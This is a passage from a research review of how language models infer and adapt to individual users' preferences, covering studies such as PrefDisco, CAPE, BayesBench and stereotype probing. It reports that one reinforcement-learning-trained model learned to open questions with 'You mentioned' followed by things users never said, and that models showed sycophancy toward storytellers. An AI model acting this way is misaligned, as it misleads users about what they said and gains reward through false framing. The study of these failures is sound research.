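The email addresses provide the clearest signs of overfitting in the GATE study. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' written descriptions than with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted "user@domain.edu". A model that applied the written rule literally would get that case wrong, but without the rule it would probably get it right. Only 26 people wrote descriptions for this task, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the overall drop may be noise.

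Li and colleagues found a similar case when they reran the recorded conversations with a newer model, GPT-4o, as the predictor. A participant said no when asked whether an address should have at least one full stop after the @ sign, but then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4o predicted that the participant would reject the address, and GPT-4 predicted that they would accept it. Li and colleagues treat the "no" as a stray answer, though it could also mean that the full stop is optional, in which case the participant was consistent and GPT-4o misread the answer. Either way, GPT-4o in effect gave this one answer a weight close to 1, while GPT-4 relied more on prior knowledge of email addresses. They found that GPT-4o was generally more sensitive to such answers and had weaker results on email addresses.

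Poor questions can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues also used Mixtral, an open-weight model, to ask the questions. When one user mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked about little else for more than a dozen turns, although its instructions called for breadth over depth. When the user finally asked to talk about running, it asked about articles on how running builds resilience in challenging times. A long transcript of this kind contains little more information than a short one, and a predictor that treats every answer as new evidence will become too confident about a single interest. On average, though, Mixtral's questions worked about as well as GPT-4's.

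Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, tested on a larger scale whether asking helps. They used language models to invent 100 people, and gave each a set of preferences about how to have a given problem explained, such as how much jargon to use. The problems came from ten existing test sets, ranging from competition mathematics to social situations. A model could ask up to five questions, which a simulated user answered truthfully but briefly, and then it had to solve the problem. GPT-4.1 scored the response r as

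alignment = Σ w_j · g_j(r, v_j),

where v_j is the level the person wants on preference j, g_j is a score of up to 5 for how well the response matches that level, and w_j is the preference's importance, with the weights adding up to 1. Each model also answered the same problems without asking anything, and again with the full list of preferences in front of it.

Across 21 models and ten test sets, responses were worse aligned after the questions than without them in 61 of the 210 combinations (29%). Each combination's result is an average over about 1,000 conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong could be quite different, though later papers have quoted the figure as 29% of attempts. In the best combination, asking achieved 40% of the improvement possible with the full list of preferences. In the worst, asking lowered alignment by half as much as the full list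 would have raised it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, out of the five allowed. Conversations with more questions tended to end with better-aligned responses (a correlation of 0.445). But when Li, Bose and colleagues forced the models to ask two, four or eight questions, asking more improved alignment on social problems and worsened it on mathematics and science.

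The models also changed things that were already fine. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to explain a percentage problem to an imaginary 70-year-old flower arranger from Hanoi, whose 23 preferences included pictures and comparisons with gardening. It asked whether she wanted the solution step by step, and she said yes. It used its other question to confirm the wording of the problem. The final answer was organised around giving the solution in steps, and its alignment score was 2.56, compared with 2.82 for the generic answer. The generic answer was already step by step and got full marks for that. It also ended by checking the arithmetic, which counted towards two other preferences, but the personalised answer left out this check.

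Unlike the failure with the email addresses, this one did not come from fitting accidental answers, because the simulated users told the truth. The model learned a real preference but let it override its ordinary habits on everything it had not asked about, where those habits would have served the person better. In Bayesian terms, an answer about steps is weak evidence about whether someone wants the arithmetic checked, so the model should barely have updated its belief about the checking.

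Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% when they had to ask. Most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences while solving the problem, since it occurred even when the models were given the preferences and didn't have to ask. This is an example of a personalisation tax, a loss of general ability from fitting a model to one user. The loss was largest on competition mathematics, but accuracy rose on one set of common-sense questions.

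Li, Bose and colleagues had three graduate students check which preferences were relevant to which problems. The students agreed only moderately, so some responses may have been counted as wrong for not meeting preferences that few real people would have. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), which also used simulated users, assistants generally needed more questions and succeeded less often as the number of hidden preferences rose from one to three.

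### Inferring what nobody asked about

If a system can ask only five questions, it has to guess the rest of the person's preferences. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, do this with a method called CAPE, which learns from other people's complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often also want worked examples. For a new user, CAPE goes through the following steps:

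1. It starts with the population's typical preferences on 15 criteria relevant to the task.
2. It picks a criterion to ask about. Depending on the version, this is the one it is least certain about or the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the others.
3. The user gives a preferred level from 1 to 5, or expresses no strong preference.
4. It updates its predictions for all the criteria it has not yet asked about.
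5. After five questions, it fills in the complete profile and passes it to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

The predictions come from Bayesian linear regression. For each criterion c, CAPE predicts the preferred level as

v_c = β_c · z + noise,

where z records which of the other 14 criteria the user has answered and what the answers were, and β_c holds the weights learned from earlier profiles. The weights have a probability distribution of their own, so CAPE can also tell how uncertain each prediction is. In one example, a user strongly rejects a conversational tone. CAPE infers that this person probably likes formality and asks about formal definitions next, whereas it asks a user with the opposite answer about humour.

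Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of the PrefDisco problem sets, with 50 simulated users for each problem. They compared it with several alternatives, including a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for how well its final response matched the user. The scores below are averages over the four sets, on a scale where a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the user's full profile scores 100.

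| Method | Questions asked | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to ask about preferences | 5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 5 | 68.5 |
| Population average | 0 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 80.8 |

Treating every user as average, without asking anything, scored 75.5. CAPE asked five questions and scored 80.8, which closed roughly a fifth of the remaining gap. Bose and colleagues emphasise its larger lead over reinforcement learning, which scored 68.5. Picking the questions at random lowered the judge's rating by only about 0.01 on a five-point scale. The learned correlations mattered much more than the choice of questions. Without them, scores stayed close to the population average even after many questions, because each user cared about only two to four criteria. For someone who cares about three of the 15, five random questions find one of them on average.

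Reinforcement learning did poorly because it had to learn the correlations and a strategy for asking at the same time, from a single score at the end of each conversation. With 20 criteria there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five questions. The trained model settled on a nearly fixed list of questions, and for one medical problem it asked eight very different users the same first three. In another version, with simulated users who gave longer answers, it learned to begin its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never mentioned. The simulated users did not object, but a real person might have, so simulation can hide this fault.

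These results provide little evidence about overfitting to an individual's answers, because the simulated users answered consistently and overfitting requires some noise. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users are noisier and that their preferences change. Language models also wrote the user profiles, and the preferences in them may be more strongly correlated than real people's. If so, CAPE's guesses about unasked preferences would be less accurate in practice. For statistical reasons, Bose and colleagues removed criteria that fewer than three users cared about, so the test left out the rarest preferences, which are the hardest to infer from other people.

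### Letting people correct the inferences

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people see and change what a model had inferred about them. Their 899 participants each made 20 choices, either between two films or between two actions in a moral dilemma. A language model had already listed reasons for choosing one option or the other and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences about what they liked. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change its strength on a five-step scale, from "skip" to "love" for films.

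The system then estimated the person's weights on the ten dimensions, θ, by minimising

misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term measures misfit under the Bradley–Terry model. The second pulls the weights towards zero, as an uninformed prior would. The third pulls them towards θ̄, the profile implied by the person's corrections, so the weights shrink towards the person's description of themselves instead of the population average.

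To test for overfitting, Wojtowicz and colleagues predicted each choice from the same person's other choices. Restricting the model to the ten named dimensions raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points on the dilemmas and 6.8 on the films, compared with ten random directions in the model's 4,096-number representation of each option. The restriction helps because it stops the model from explaining a choice by one of the thousands of irrelevant differences between two films. The names themselves may not improve accuracy, because on films the predictions were no better than with ten unnamed dimensions chosen by principal components analysis, a standard statistical method. The main benefit of the names is that people can read and correct the inferences.

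The corrections had mixed effects on accuracy:

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most after only a few choices, when there was little other evidence, and helped less as choices accumulated. The best values of μ were smaller than the one used in the live experiment, so that experiment had given the corrections too much weight. What people say about their preferences is evidence, but it can be wrong, as with the person who wrote that email addresses must end in ".com", and a system can overfit to it just as it can to a choice.

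In every condition, participants preferred the summaries based on their corrections. The preference was clear even for films with keep-or-remove corrections, where the corrections had not improved the predictions at all. A user's approval of a profile is therefore poor evidence that the profile is accurate. These experiments also compared different ways of using one person's choices, so they do not show how much using those choices improves on assuming that the person is average.

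People can notice errors that automatic tests miss. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, built a research assistant that infers an editable profile from papers the user selects. In interviews, 21 users found 73% of its profiles, suggested actions and reports satisfactory, but identified nine kinds of error. In one, "overclaim", the profile presented something true of only some of a researcher's papers as true of the researcher in general. This is close to overfitting, since it treats an incidental feature of a small sample as a lasting trait. When language models were asked to predict the users' satisfaction, they never did better than always guessing the most common rating. PrefDisco and CAPE both use language models as judges, so their scores may also miss things that matter to users.

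Even an accurate profile can be applied to queries it doesn't suit. Before the interviews, Balepur and colleagues had compared personalised and generic suggestions for handling a query, using simulated researchers and a language model as the judge. Depending on the model, 16% to 28% of the personalised suggestions contradicted the query, compared with about 7% to 11% of the generic ones. The conflicts were often worst when the query had little to do with the researcher's papers, which suggests over-personalisation. Correcting the profile would not prevent this, but the assistant also lets users reject a suggestion before it writes the report.

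### Using other people's preferences to fill the gaps

CAPE fills in a profile using a more specific form of shrinkage, pulling the estimate of an unasked preference towards the average of people who gave similar answers rather than of everyone. This can reduce overfitting, but it also introduces other errors.

Suppose that liking short answers and disliking worked examples have a correlation of 0.6, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. The tennis reader's liking for short answers is one standard deviation above average, and for simplicity the system has the exact value. Its best estimate is that the reader dislikes examples by 0.6. Across the whole population, estimating this way reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.64. But if this reader actually likes examples by one standard deviation, the squared error is 1.6², or 2.56, compared with 1 if the system had assumed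 an average preference. Neither preference is extreme, so the larger error comes only from their unusual combination.

More choices of the same kind will not correct this error, as with the short answers that always had bullet points. The system needs evidence about examples themselves, but the reader has never mentioned them and may not realise that the system has inferred a preference. Bose and colleagues warn that systems can rely too heavily on inferred preferences and inherit bias from population data. They recommend that systems disclose when a response depends on an inference and let users correct it.

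Other people's data are more reliable for working out what to ask a user than for predicting the answers. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), an assistant learned from simulated people before real people tried it. The results suggested that learning from a population can identify the dimensions on which people commonly differ, but cannot fully determine what a particular user wants on each. For example, a system could learn from other readers that length and examples both matter, then ask a new reader about each.

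The source of the population data also matters. A developer without records from earlier users might ask a language model what people usually prefer, but this can be worse than having no information. Arcanjo and colleagues tried it with several models. On two datasets, Gemma-3-12B gave such implausibly large monetary values that its predictions had a higher loss than those from an uninformed prior.

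The case for inferring unasked preferences is still weak for real users. CAPE's gain of about five points over the population average comes from simulated people, whose preferences may be unusually predictable. A better test would have a system like CAPE use real users' answers to predict preferences it had not asked about, then compare its predictions with the population average and with predictions made from another person's answers. It should also report results separately for people with unusual combinations of preferences, since predictions for them could get worse even if the average improves.

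## Tests of what models assume about a person they know little about

CAPE took its population prior from other people's complete profiles. A new service has no such profiles, so its assistant's assumptions about a new user come from the language model itself. These assumptions may be inaccurate from the start, or they may be reasonable at first but change too little or too much as the user says more. Further answers will correct a bad first guess only if the model uses them properly, so the first guess and the updating need separate tests.

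### How accurate the first guess is

Arcanjo and colleagues expressed a language model's assumptions as an explicit prior. The coefficients in choice formulas have no natural units, so a model has no reference point for estimating them, and the researchers asked for amounts of money instead. For a survey of Swiss travellers choosing between a train, a car and a proposed magnetic-levitation line, they had the model estimate how many francs a given traveller would pay to save an hour. An answer of 30 francs means that an extra minute of travel deters the traveller as much as an extra half franc on the fare. The researchers centred the prior on these answers and chose its spread themselves.

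They tested 100 people from each of seven datasets, using priors from Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each prior predicted correctly before the system had seen any of the person's choices. The survey prior comes from a hierarchical model fitted to several hundred or more other respondents.

| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Model told the task | Model also told about the person | Survey prior |
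|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 |
| Cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 |
| Electric cars, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 |
| Beer, US | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 |

When the language model was given a description of the person, its prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, both on travel datasets, are slightly overstated because the uninformed prior did worse than random guessing there. Compared with random guessing, the gain is about 37 points instead of 40 on London trips and about 28 instead of 37 on Swiss travel.

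The description of the person raised accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on the other four, although only the drop for credit cards was statistically significant. The credit-card descriptions gave only age, gender and income, and the model apparently drew wrong conclusions from them. Most of the prior's value came from general knowledge about the choice, for example that people dislike long journeys and high prices.

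Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many surveyed users the language model's prior was worth, by fitting hierarchical models to larger and larger surveys until they predicted better than the prior. Measured by log-loss, which penalises a prediction more heavily the less probability it gave to the person's actual choice, the prior was worth between about 6 and 40 surveyed users. Measured by accuracy, it was worth about six at most, except on beer, where it was worth about 65. A developer who can survey even 50 people will therefore usually get a better prior from them than from the language model.

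The informed prior's early advantage also fades quickly. On London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior matched its accuracy after one observed choice.

### Ranges that leave no room to learn

A prior needs a spread as well as a centre, because the spread determines how far each answer can move the estimate. Arcanjo and colleagues asked the model for a plausible range around each of its numbers. They tested this only on the Swiss travel data, where they had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system learned from choices as fast as it did with their own fixed spread.

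The ranges as stated gave a log-loss of 0.883 before the traveller made any choices and 0.842 after six, so the choices barely changed the predictions. With ranges 16 times as wide, log-loss fell from 0.975 to 0.618. The narrow ranges were better for a new user but much worse for one who had made six choices, so a developer who tested only on new users would pick the wrong setting.

In the shrinkage formula, a standard deviation 16 times too small makes the variance between people, t, 256 times too small. A prior that should carry as much weight as four answers then carries as much as 1,024.

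Arcanjo and colleagues separated the effects of the prior's centre and spread by swapping them between the model's prior and the survey prior. Before the system had seen any choices, giving the model's prior the survey's spread changed its accuracy by at most two percentage points, so most of its disadvantage came from a less accurate centre. The spread mattered more later. After 11 credit-card choices, the model's centre predicted 70.9% of choices correctly with the fixed spread and 77.5% with the survey's spread, close to the full survey prior's 77.9%. The survey's spread reflects how much people differ on each feature and which preferences go together, so it guides which assumptions the system revises first.

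They also asked the model the same question eight times and used the variation between its answers as the prior's spread. This prior was also too narrow. The answers differed because a language model picks its words partly at random, and that variation is far smaller than the real uncertainty about a stranger's tastes.

### Why repeating the question does not help

Averaging many guesses works well when their errors are unrelated. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) checked whether this is true of the errors in language models' guesses. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient in small regressions, such as the effect of floor area on a house's price. Their data contained no users, but a developer who asks a model about a new user's tastes faces the same problem.

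The errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two companies' models. An average of 20 answers was no more accurate than one answer.

To see why this can produce false certainty, write the model's k-th answer as

m_k = β + b + e_k,

where β is the true value, b is an error common to all the answers and e_k is an error specific to this one. Averaging K answers shrinks the specific errors but leaves b untouched. A common formula for combining independent sources, the logarithmic pool, nevertheless divides the stated variance by K. Suppose the true value is 0, the shared error is 1 and each answer has a stated standard deviation of 1. One answer is then off by about one standard deviation, which is unremarkable. Pooling 25 answers gives an estimate near 1 with a stated standard deviation of 0.2, so the truth is now five standard deviations away. Zou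 and Liu prove that, as K grows, the probability that the pool's credible region contains the true value falls to zero.

A plain average of 25 answers from one model becomes falsely certain if the developer counts them as 25 independent pieces of evidence. The developer can avoid this by keeping the average stated variance and adding the variation between answers, though the result is no more accurate.

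Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report the overall association between a feature and the outcome, whereas a regression needs the feature's effect with the others held fixed. For example, houses with more bedrooms are usually larger, so bedrooms go with high prices even if an extra bedroom adds little to a house of a given size. When Zou and Liu removed this pattern, the correlation between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to between 0.09 and 0.78. A model could similarly confuse the tennis reader's liking for short answers with a liking for bullets, and asking it again would not help.

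On 18 further regression problems with 20 data points each, the models' priors beat the strongest conventional method on six, did 9% to 57% worse on four, and made little difference on the other eight. In three problems based on physical or economic formulas, Gemini got the direction of every real effect right and gave irrelevant variables a value of zero, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. This suggests that models can predict whether people dislike waiting more reliably than how much they will pay to avoid it.

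The models' stated uncertainty didn't reliably indicate when to trust them. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu tried a rule that fully accepted the model's prior if it looked close enough to the data and otherwise rejected it, but the rule accepted some harmful priors. Mixing the model's prior with a conventional one, weighted by how well each explained the data, kept the excess error within 7.5%, compared with up to 13.9% for the rule.

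### Learning from five flights

Even a poor prior does limited harm if the system learns from the person's choices. Arcanjo and colleagues compared their Bayesian updates with the usual shortcut of putting past choices in the language model's context and asking it to predict the next one. On four of the seven datasets, the shortcut fell further behind as choices accumulated, by up to 17 percentage points. On the other three, it started lower and improved about as fast.

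*Can Language Models Perform Implicit Bayesian Inference over User Preference States?* (Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler task, which makes it possible to see what goes wrong. An assistant recommends flights to a simulated user over several rounds. The version used in later work has five rounds, each offering three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one and then learns which one the user prefers. The user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and always picks the flight with the highest weighted total.

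This allows at most 625 possible users, so a program called the Bayesian assistant can track how likely each one is, updating the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every choice. Suppose the tennis reader picks a slow, cheap flight over a fast, expensive one. Users who care about speed but not price become less likely. Users who want to save money and users who enjoy long flights both remain possible, and the assistant needs a slow, expensive flight in a later round to tell them apart.

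Qiu and colleagues found that the Gemma 2 models did poorly on this task compared with the Bayesian assistant. Their performance stayed constant as they received more information, so the models were underfitting.

In a follow-up, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu and colleagues trained models to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including those that turned out to be wrong. They concluded that models can learn this kind of reasoning from examples and apply it in new domains. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues compared three versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The untrained version agreed with the Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is chance level when choosing among three flights. The version trained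 on users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the version trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time.

A model learns more from an assistant's guesses than from the user's true choices, probably because nobody could infer the true choices from the evidence in early rounds. Training on those choices rewards the model for being right by chance, while the assistant's recommendations always follow from what the user has already shown.

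Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested how the trained models handled evidence. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference, so the models were not giving the latest choice undue weight. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one made no significant difference either, but replacing three lowered agreement. When the version trained on the assistant's recommendations disagreed with the assistant, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice, and it disagreed more often when the assistant was unsure. It was still more decisive than the assistant, putting more probability on the flight it picked.

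Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recover a quantity from a model's internal numbers. From the model trained on recommendations, the probes recovered estimates of the user's preferences fairly close to the Bayesian assistant's. The estimates from the model trained on true choices were less accurate, and the model did not make full use of them. When the researchers passed these estimates to the Bayesian assistant's decision rule, it used them better than the model had. Copying in the estimates from the model trained on recommendations raised this model's agreement with the assistant, but not to the other model's level. A system can therefore fail to personalise even when it has inferred something correct about the user.

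Testers can make such failures visible by having the model write down its estimates. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model to state its estimates of eight weights that describe a person's taste in films, and a score for every candidate film, before it recommends one. A tester can then see whether a bad recommendation came from a wrong estimate or from the model ignoring a correct one.

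### Larger models can go too far

The flight results might suggest that the main risk is ignoring the user. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found errors in both directions. They tested seven open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The simplest task was to predict the next flip of a biased coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads after h heads in n flips is

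(h + 1)/(n + 2).

After 15 heads in 20 flips, this is 16/22, or 73%. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently moved towards 0% or 100%. If the tennis reader chose the shorter of two answers 15 times out of 20, a model that moves towards the extremes might treat this as a fixed rule and never offer a long answer again.

This is overfitting. The model may be putting too much weight on the last flip, or it may be exaggerating what the whole sequence shows.

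Samanta and colleagues next gave the models film ratings from four types of user, derived from real rating records. They replaced the film titles with neutral labels, so the models had to rely on the ratings. After each rating, they asked the model which type the user was and how the user would rate one more film. The table shows the average distance from the Bayesian answer for some of the models, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 100.

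| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models were better at inferring the user's type, but their predicted ratings were further from the Bayesian ones. They may have been overconfident, putting nearly all their probability on one rating when several were plausible. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the models saw only each type's average rating for each film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full range of ratings. Telling a model which type it had inferred improved some predictions, but the gains were small and uneven.

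A third task used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Models either read each story in neutral instalments or received the same facts in conversation with a simulated writer. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault. This bias was strongest early on, while the facts were ambiguous, and it shrank in larger models as evidence arrived. By the end, conversation had made verdicts less accurate for writers who were at fault and more accurate for those who were not, so the average error changed little for most models.

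This bias resembles a prior in the user's favour, and an average could easily hide it. It is closer to sycophancy than to overfitting, because it depends on who is telling the story and not on any preferences they have revealed. The writer's style also affected the replies. When writers blamed themselves, models reassured them even where the evidence supported the blame, although the final verdicts did not differ significantly by style.

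### Answers that drop out of the conversation

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found in *BED-LLM* that when language models guess at something hidden, such as the animal in a game of Twenty Questions, they often propose candidates that earlier answers have ruled out. This happened even with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and more often as the conversation grew longer. The models also became too confident too early, concentrating on a handful of possibilities before receiving any answers, even when the prompt encouraged variety.

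Their method, BED-LLM, has the model generate a varied list of candidates, work out how likely each one makes every answer given so far, and filter out any that make an answer too unlikely. It then treats the remaining candidates as equally probable and asks the question expected to narrow them down most. With BED-LLM, GPT-4o identified 93% of the animals. When Choudhury and colleagues removed the filter and relied on the conversation alone to update the candidates, the figure fell to 25%. For household objects and other things, it fell from 64% to 19%. The filter helped in every combination of model and category they tested.

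A filter that rejected every candidate inconsistent with even one answer would discard a real person's true preferences whenever they gave a stray answer. If they did so 5% of the time, the chance of at least one stray answer would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, over five questions and 64% over 20. Choudhury and colleagues use a probability threshold to allow for some error, but setting it involves the same compromise as shrinkage, because a strict threshold overfits to mistakes and a loose one lets the model ignore what the person said.

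Recommending films is a better test of personalisation than guessing animals. BED-LLM asked each of 200 simulated users up to five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. The simulated users rated these recommendations higher than those of a model left to choose its own questions, but the advantage was smaller than in Twenty Questions. The advantage was clearest when different models played the user and the assistant, which is closer to real use than a model questioning a copy of itself.

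Models can overlook preferences that users explicitly state. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) reports that recommendations often conflicted with something the user had said a few turns earlier, and that the problem grew as conversations got longer. A simple reminder to consider the user's preferences worked better than some more elaborate prompts, which suggests that the models still had the information but did not apply it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a similar decline in strategic games, where models' updates were close to Bayesian at first but became less so as play continued.

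A longer conversation therefore gives a model more evidence about the user but doesn't necessarily make its assumptions about them more accurate. In the shrinkage formula, the weight on the user's own answers can only grow as answers accumulate, but a language model can effectively give an answer less weight simply because that answer is now further back in the text.

### When a hobby stands in for an answer

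A model that has little direct evidence about a user may draw on stereotypes. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested this in three open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 14,000 scripted conversations. The simulated users asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that research has linked to a particular age, gender, race or social class. Some users first introduced themselves, for example as a 16-year-old, and others did not.

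They used probes to find out which group, if any, each model's internal state indicated the user belonged to. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. A probe shows only that the information can be recovered from the model's internal state, not that the model uses it, and Gemma's results after neutral topics were erratic. But the generated text sometimes reflected the same assumption. When asked for a story about the user at a festival from "my culture", Llama 3.1 wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

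When users who had not introduced themselves asked the models what their race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of answers, so asking directly would not have revealed any of this.

The more serious failure occurred when users stated their identity and then mentioned interests associated with another group. For several groups, including non-binary and white users, Gemma's probe indicated the stereotyped group more often (56% to 74% of the time) than the one the user stated (24% to 39%). Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. In addition, 7.8% to 26.3% more of Gemma's written answers mentioned the stereotyped gender.

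Bayes' rule does not support this. Suppose a hobby is three times as common among women as among men. Starting from even odds, one mention raises the probability that the user is a woman to 75%. Six such hobbies, treated as independent evidence, raise it to 99.9%, which is too high because hobbies tend to go together. Once a man has said he is a man, his hobbies are no further evidence of his gender. They are still evidence of what he enjoys, which is what an assistant needs to know to recommend activities.

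Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the error by adjusting the models' internal state towards the identity the user had stated. For users who had stated no identity, they tried adjusting it towards "no information", but the models' answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models don't hold a fixed set of assumptions about each group, because the results depend on how the user's identity is signalled. The researchers sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The right advice never depended on the user's race or gender. Each request signalled the user's identity through a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label, and the researchers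 measured how far the advice moved from what the model gave without any signal.

Different signals for the same racial group changed answers in ways that had an average correlation of only about 0.66, compared with about 0.98 for the same kind of signal across Black and white users. So which answers changed depended more on the form of the signal than on the group. A correlation does not detect a constant gap, such as every recommended salary being $5,000 lower for one group, so Tonneau and colleagues also compared average outcomes. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, answers were more favourable for Black users with some signals and less favourable with others.

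They trace the differences partly to how strongly each signal indicates a group to the model, and partly to other features of the wording. An earlier conversation, for instance, also has a topic and a writing style. A developer who removes a bias that appears with first names may therefore leave one that appears with dialect, and an audit that uses only one kind of signal cannot establish what a model assumes about a group.

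### Telling the errors apart

These faults can look the same to a user, who just gets a bad recommendation, but they appear at different times. A wrong prior causes errors before the person has answered anything. Too much weight on the prior keeps predictions from improving as answers arrive, and too much weight on the last answer makes predictions depend on the order of the answers.

| Study | Error |
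|---|---|
| Arcanjo and colleagues | A partly wrong prior, with far too much weight if the system uses the stated ranges |
| Zou and Liu | A wrong prior on some problems, with too much weight if repeated answers count as independent |
| Qiu and colleagues | Too little use of the user's choices, as if the prior had too much weight |
| Samanta and colleagues | Too much weight on the prior in small models, and too much on the evidence in large ones |
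| Choudhury and colleagues | A prior limited to a few possibilities, and failure to use earlier answers |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | A wrong prior based on stereotypes, which can outweigh the user's own statement |
| Tonneau and colleagues | A wrong prior that changes with the form of the signal |

None of these tests isolates whether models give too much weight to the last answer. The models that neglected earlier answers in Twenty Questions may have favoured recent ones, but Choudhury and colleagues did not vary the order. Tsvilodub and colleagues did vary it and found no effect, though only in models trained for the task. The clearest example of a single answer having undue influence is GPT-4o's reading of one stray "no" about email addresses. For an assistant not trained for the task and talking to a real person, there is stronger evidence that it fails to revise its assumptions or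 loses track of answers than that it gives the latest answer too much weight.

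## Experiments that train or adapt a reward model for each user

A language model that keeps a user's answers in its context can fail to use them later in the conversation. A reward model fitted to the user avoids this by storing what it has learned in its parameters, but it can overfit if the user has given only a few answers. How many answers a person must give before fitting helps depends largely on how much the model relies on data from other people.

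### The main designs

The simplest design trains a separate reward model for each person, using only that person's choices. A network with billions of parameters can fit a handful of choices in countless ways.

Another design gives each user a learned vector and feeds it into one shared network along with the prompt and the response. The vector can change how the network treats any aspect of the text. In a variant called variational preference learning (VPL), a second network computes the vector from the user's past comparisons, so the model needs no further training for a new user.

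Models with shared reward features allow less freedom, because the user's vector only sets how much each feature counts. Kang describes this as the standard representation in research on personalisation. Barreto and colleagues use it, as do Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) in PReF (*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*). LoRe also uses it, but its weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which makes it slightly less flexible.

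Meta-learning trains a system to adapt well from few examples. At each training step, the system adapts to one user on some of that person's comparisons, then predicts the same person's choices in others. Training the system to improve these held-out predictions penalises ways of adapting that memorise coincidences. Group preference optimisation (GPO) does this with a network that reads a few comparisons and predicts the next one. Other methods learn starting weights that are then adjusted for each new user.

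### Mixing one user's loss with a generic user's

Dong and colleagues tested a user-vector design called Personalized RM, which trains every comparison twice, once with the vector of the user u who made it and once with the vector of a generic user u₀. If y is the response the person picked, the loss is

−[ α log P(y preferred to y′ | x, u) + (1 − α) log P(y preferred to y′ | x, u₀) ],

averaged over all the comparisons. At α = 1 only the user-specific predictions count, and at α = 0 only the generic ones do.

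Suppose one network has memorised the tennis reader's choices. It gives each choice a probability of 0.99 with the reader's vector and 0.5 with the generic one. A second network has learned patterns that many people share, and gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. With α = 1, the losses are 0.01 and 0.22, so training favours the first network. With α = 0.5, they are 0.35 and 0.29, so training favours the second. Including the generic term also trains a vector that the system can use for new users.

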